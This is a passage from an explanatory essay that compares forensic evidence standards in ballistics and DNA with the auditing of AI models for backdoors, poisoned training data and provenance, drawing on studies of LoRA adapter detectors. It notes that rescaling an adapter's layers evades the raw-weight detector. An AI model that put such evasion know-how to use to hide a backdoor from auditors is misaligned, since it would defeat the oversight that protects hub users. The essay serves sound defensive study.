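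When a miss does that much damage, even a weak signal is useful. Suppose missing one harmful model is as bad as running 1,000 needless checks. Checking an upload is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 2,000 uploads is harmful, checking them at random isn't worthwhile. But if a high adapter rank is three times as common among harmful uploads as among harmless ones, about 1 in 670 high-rank uploads is harmful, so checking those is worthwhile. The hub can make this decision without knowing why harmful uploads are more likely to have a high rank.

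Among real uploads, training settings are fairly weak evidence. In the CivitAI collection, at least half of the adult adapters had a rank of 64 or more, but so did at least a quarter of the ordinary ones. The middle half of the learning rates covered the same range in both groups. The sizes of the weight changes were much more informative, and alone they separated the two groups about as well as the full detectors did.

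### Why the accuracy may not last

An uploader can change an artefact without changing what the model does. For example, rescaling an adapter's layers weakened the raw-weight detector, and it takes only a few lines of code and no retraining.

False alarms based on training method also affect the same developers repeatedly. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless adapters at random, a developer with 20 harmless uploads can expect fewer than one flag on average. If that 2% instead consists of every harmless adapter made with one training method, a developer who uses that method will have all 20 flagged. The developer could avoid the flags only by changing methods, which wouldn't make the adapters any safer.

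Ordinary developers change their habits too. Suppose 60% of harmful adapters and 20% of harmless ones have a high rank, and then a popular training program raises its default rank, so that 90% of both groups do. High rank is then no longer evidence of harm, and a hub that flags it will flag 90% of harmless uploads instead of 20%. The hub could keep remeasuring the detector, but that requires a steady supply of recent harmful models with known labels, and even Suriyakumar and colleagues had very few.

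These are strong objections to relying on artefacts alone, but weaker objections to using them at all, because some people who upload harmful models won't bother to disguise them. A hub could keep the artefact score separate from the score for content or behaviour, and drop the artefact score when it stops working. A single classifier trained on all of this evidence may depend mostly on the artefacts, and its users might not notice.

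### Leads and verdicts

Police already use some firearms evidence as a lead, though it is not strong enough to conclude an inquiry. In 1997 the US firearms bureau, ATF, set up the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN). It contains only evidence from criminal investigations, unlike the database of new guns that the National Research Council advised against. Laboratories photograph cartridge cases from crime scenes and from guns recovered by police. Software then compares each new image with the stored ones and ranks the possible matches.

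A trained technician reviews the candidates on a screen. Under ATF's *Minimum Required Operating Standards for National Integrated Ballistic Information Network Sites* (2026), a second qualified person must independently agree before the laboratory sends out a *lead*, which the standards define as "an unconfirmed, potential association". The lead becomes a *hit* only after a firearms examiner compares the actual cartridge cases under a microscope. According to ATF's *Fact Sheet*, the network holds about 7.7 million items and produced 193,269 leads in fiscal year 2025.

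A "lead" and a "hit" have different legal consequences. The United States Attorneys' Bulletin (2017) told prosecutors to use a lead only for intelligence. They could not present a lead in court or use it to support a search warrant, which required a hit.

A flag based on training artefacts can serve as a lead. A hub could use it to decide which uploads to test first, to spend more computing time searching for triggers, or to ask the uploader about the training data. An honest developer loses little from any of these. Removing the model or telling users that it has a backdoor treats the flag as proof, so someone should observe the behaviour first. The rule on search warrants suggests some caution about intermediate steps, such as demanding private training data or blocking a model for weeks.

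An examiner using a microscope sees the same marks that appear in the database photographs, only in more detail, so strong subclass marks can cause false matches at both steps. Model auditors can avoid this problem by following up a flag with a different kind of test, because a second detector run on the weights may just find the same artefact.

Even when a flag is treated only as a lead, the evidence behind it must be strong enough to justify following it up. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* (Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues, 2022) points out that DNA scientists often need a larger likelihood ratio for a lead than for a court case, because early in an investigation there may be nothing else to connect a person to the crime, and police don't have the resources to pursue many false leads. Similarly, a hub can act on weak evidence if it can test a flagged model automatically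 for a few cents, but it needs stronger evidence if a human has to investigate every flag.

### Source and activity

Whether a flag is enough also depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Forensic scientists use the *hierarchy of propositions*, which Cook, Evett and colleagues published in 1998, to keep different conclusions apart. *Source* propositions concern where a trace came from, *activity* propositions concern what someone did, and *offence* propositions concern whether it was a crime. The middle column below follows examples from the University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* where it can, and the last column is a rough equivalent for models:

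| Level | In a criminal case | In a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The bullet came from this gun | The adapter learned from poisoned data |
| Activity | The defendant fired the gun | The model changes a web address when it sees the trigger |
| Offence | The defendant committed murder | Someone planted the backdoor to attack users |

Each step up the hierarchy requires more information. *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions* (2026) gives the example of a person whose DNA is on the handle of a knife used in a stabbing. The prosecution says this person stabbed the victim. The defence says the person shook hands with the attacker, who then picked up the knife. Both sides agree whose DNA it is, so a more precise DNA match wouldn't help. The court needs to know how easily DNA passes from hand to hand and how long it lasts.

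Sometimes the higher question calls for different evidence. Hicks and colleagues imagine two men who both admit they were in a stolen car when it crashed, but each says the other was driving. Finding their DNA somewhere in the car would be useless, but knowing whose DNA is on which airbag could help.

Evidence of how a model was made doesn't show whether the training worked. Of the 64 models that Bulut trained on rules proposed by another language model, only 45% passed the behaviour check. Suppose that 45% of models trained on a certain kind of poisoned data also learn the behaviour from it, and that a flagged model has a 95% chance of having been trained on such data. The chance that the flagged model has the behaviour because of that data is then 0.95 × 0.45, or about 43%. A perfect detector would raise this only to 45%.

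More poisoned training data doesn't always produce more of the behaviour, either. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the model trained entirely on poisoned lists never showed the behaviour, although its training data looked the most incriminating.

The developers of a detector might report only that an adapter seems to have learned from poisoned data, and let the hub draw its own conclusions. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* (2016) criticises the same habit among DNA scientists. Reporting only on whose DNA was found feels safe to the scientist, but it doesn't help the court decide what that person did, and a court that confuses the two questions may convict an innocent person. Similarly, a moderator who reads "trained on poisoned data" will probably take it to mean "backdoored". The developers should therefore also report how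 often models trained on such data had a backdoor when tested, or say that nobody has measured it.

Evidence about the source can occasionally settle the activity too. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* (2013) describes a rape case in which the defendant says he has never met the complainant, but his DNA profile matches semen from swabs taken within hours of the alleged rape. If the defence doesn't dispute that someone raped her, the match is almost as strong as evidence that he did it as it is as evidence that the semen is his. The closest equivalent for models is an exact copy of an adapter with a known, working backdoor. The copy has the same weights, so on the same base model it has the same backdoor. If someone has fine-tuned the copy further, an auditor has to test whether the backdoor still works.

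Training a model on child abuse images can matter regardless of what the model learned, because anyone who trained on such images had them, and possessing them is a crime. Suriyakumar and colleagues' detector flagged 2% to 4% of the adult adapters, and they suspect that some of these really were trained partly on abuse images. They recommend further inspection to find out.

### Does one model derive from another?

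Some disputes are only about provenance. Meta's licence, for example, requires companies to acknowledge publicly when their products use its Llama 3 models. Whether a company has broken that rule depends on where its model came from, not on how the model behaves.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test for cases where Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy of it. She could compare the two models' answers, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than true derivatives do. If Alice treated resemblance as proof of copying, she would make the same kind of mistake as an examiner who takes a subclass mark for an individual one.

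The test uses the order in which Alice's model saw its training examples. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, and models remember later examples slightly better. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026), co-author Potts compares this to a parchment on which older writing still shows faintly beneath the new. Alice measures the probability that Bob's model assigns to each example in a sample of her training data. She then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in her training order.

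The *null hypothesis* is that Bob's model is independent of Alice's training run. If that is true, her order is just one random shuffle among many, and it is no more likely than the others to correlate with the probabilities from Bob's model. Alice can reshuffle the positions 999 times and recalculate the correlation each time. If the real order gives a higher correlation than all 999 reshuffles, the *p-value* is 1 in 1,000. Under the null hypothesis the real order is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so if Alice accuses Bob only when the p-value is 1% or lower, she has a 1% chance of accusing him wrongly. (In practice, the researchers calculate the p-value from a formula, without reshuffling.)

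This guarantee on the false positive rate holds whatever data Bob used and however he trained, because Alice shuffled her training data at random. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two Pythia models trained on nearly the same text in different orders. One correlated clearly with its own training order, while the other's correlation with the first model's order was close to zero. A backdoor detector can't have a similar guarantee, because nobody assigns backdoors to public models at random.

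The correlations are usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but Alice can use many examples. With a million of them, chance produces correlations of around 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models against their known parents, and the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. The three models that best escaped detection were small and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that a Pythia model popular with researchers had almost certainly learned from a different version of its dataset than the one listed in its documentation.

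A low p-value rules out only independence. If Alice has published her data and its order, someone who trained a new model on the same examples in the same order would probably get a low p-value too. The three weak results show that a high p-value doesn't clear Bob. Alice also needs a record of her training order. Many developers won't disclose theirs, so outsiders often can't check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

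Auditors can use a proven link to a backdoored parent model to decide which models to test for the parent's trigger, but the link doesn't prove that those models have the backdoor.

### What was an adapter trained on?

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tried to recover the subject area of an adapter's training data. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model, two on each of 18 public datasets, with almost identical settings. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, text in other languages, and creative writing. Separate classifiers used the weights, the activations, or the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine." Rane tested each classifier on adapters from a dataset that it hadn't seen:

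| What the classifier used | Correct subject, unseen dataset | 95% interval | Correct dataset, when seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 19% to 64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% | 42% to 81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42% to 86% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | | 6% |

The intervals are wide because Rane treated each dataset, rather than each adapter, as one observation. The interval for weights includes 20%, so that result could be due to chance.

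Recognising a familiar dataset was much easier than recognising a subject. In a pilot, Rane had held back only one of the two adapters from each dataset, and the classifier got every subject right. A control with shuffled labels then showed that it had only recognised the datasets. Rank also caused errors. When Rane tested five adapters of rank 64, the classifier that used weights called all of them medical, though only one was. The classifier that used outputs gave each dataset the same answer at every rank.

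A classifier that detects how a model was made can also be confounded. If it is meant to identify the subject area of an adapter's training data, it may instead detect which dataset was used or the adapter's rank, which are also part of how the adapter was made.

A hub might use such a classifier to check whether adapters match their descriptions. If 50 of 1,000 adapters had false descriptions, a classifier that is right 64% of the time would wrongly flag about 340 of the 950 with accurate descriptions. That might be accurate enough to decide which uploaders to ask about their data, but not to accuse anyone. Rane had only $30 for cloud computing, and the weight classifier didn't use the directions of the weight changes, so its accuracy could probably be improved.
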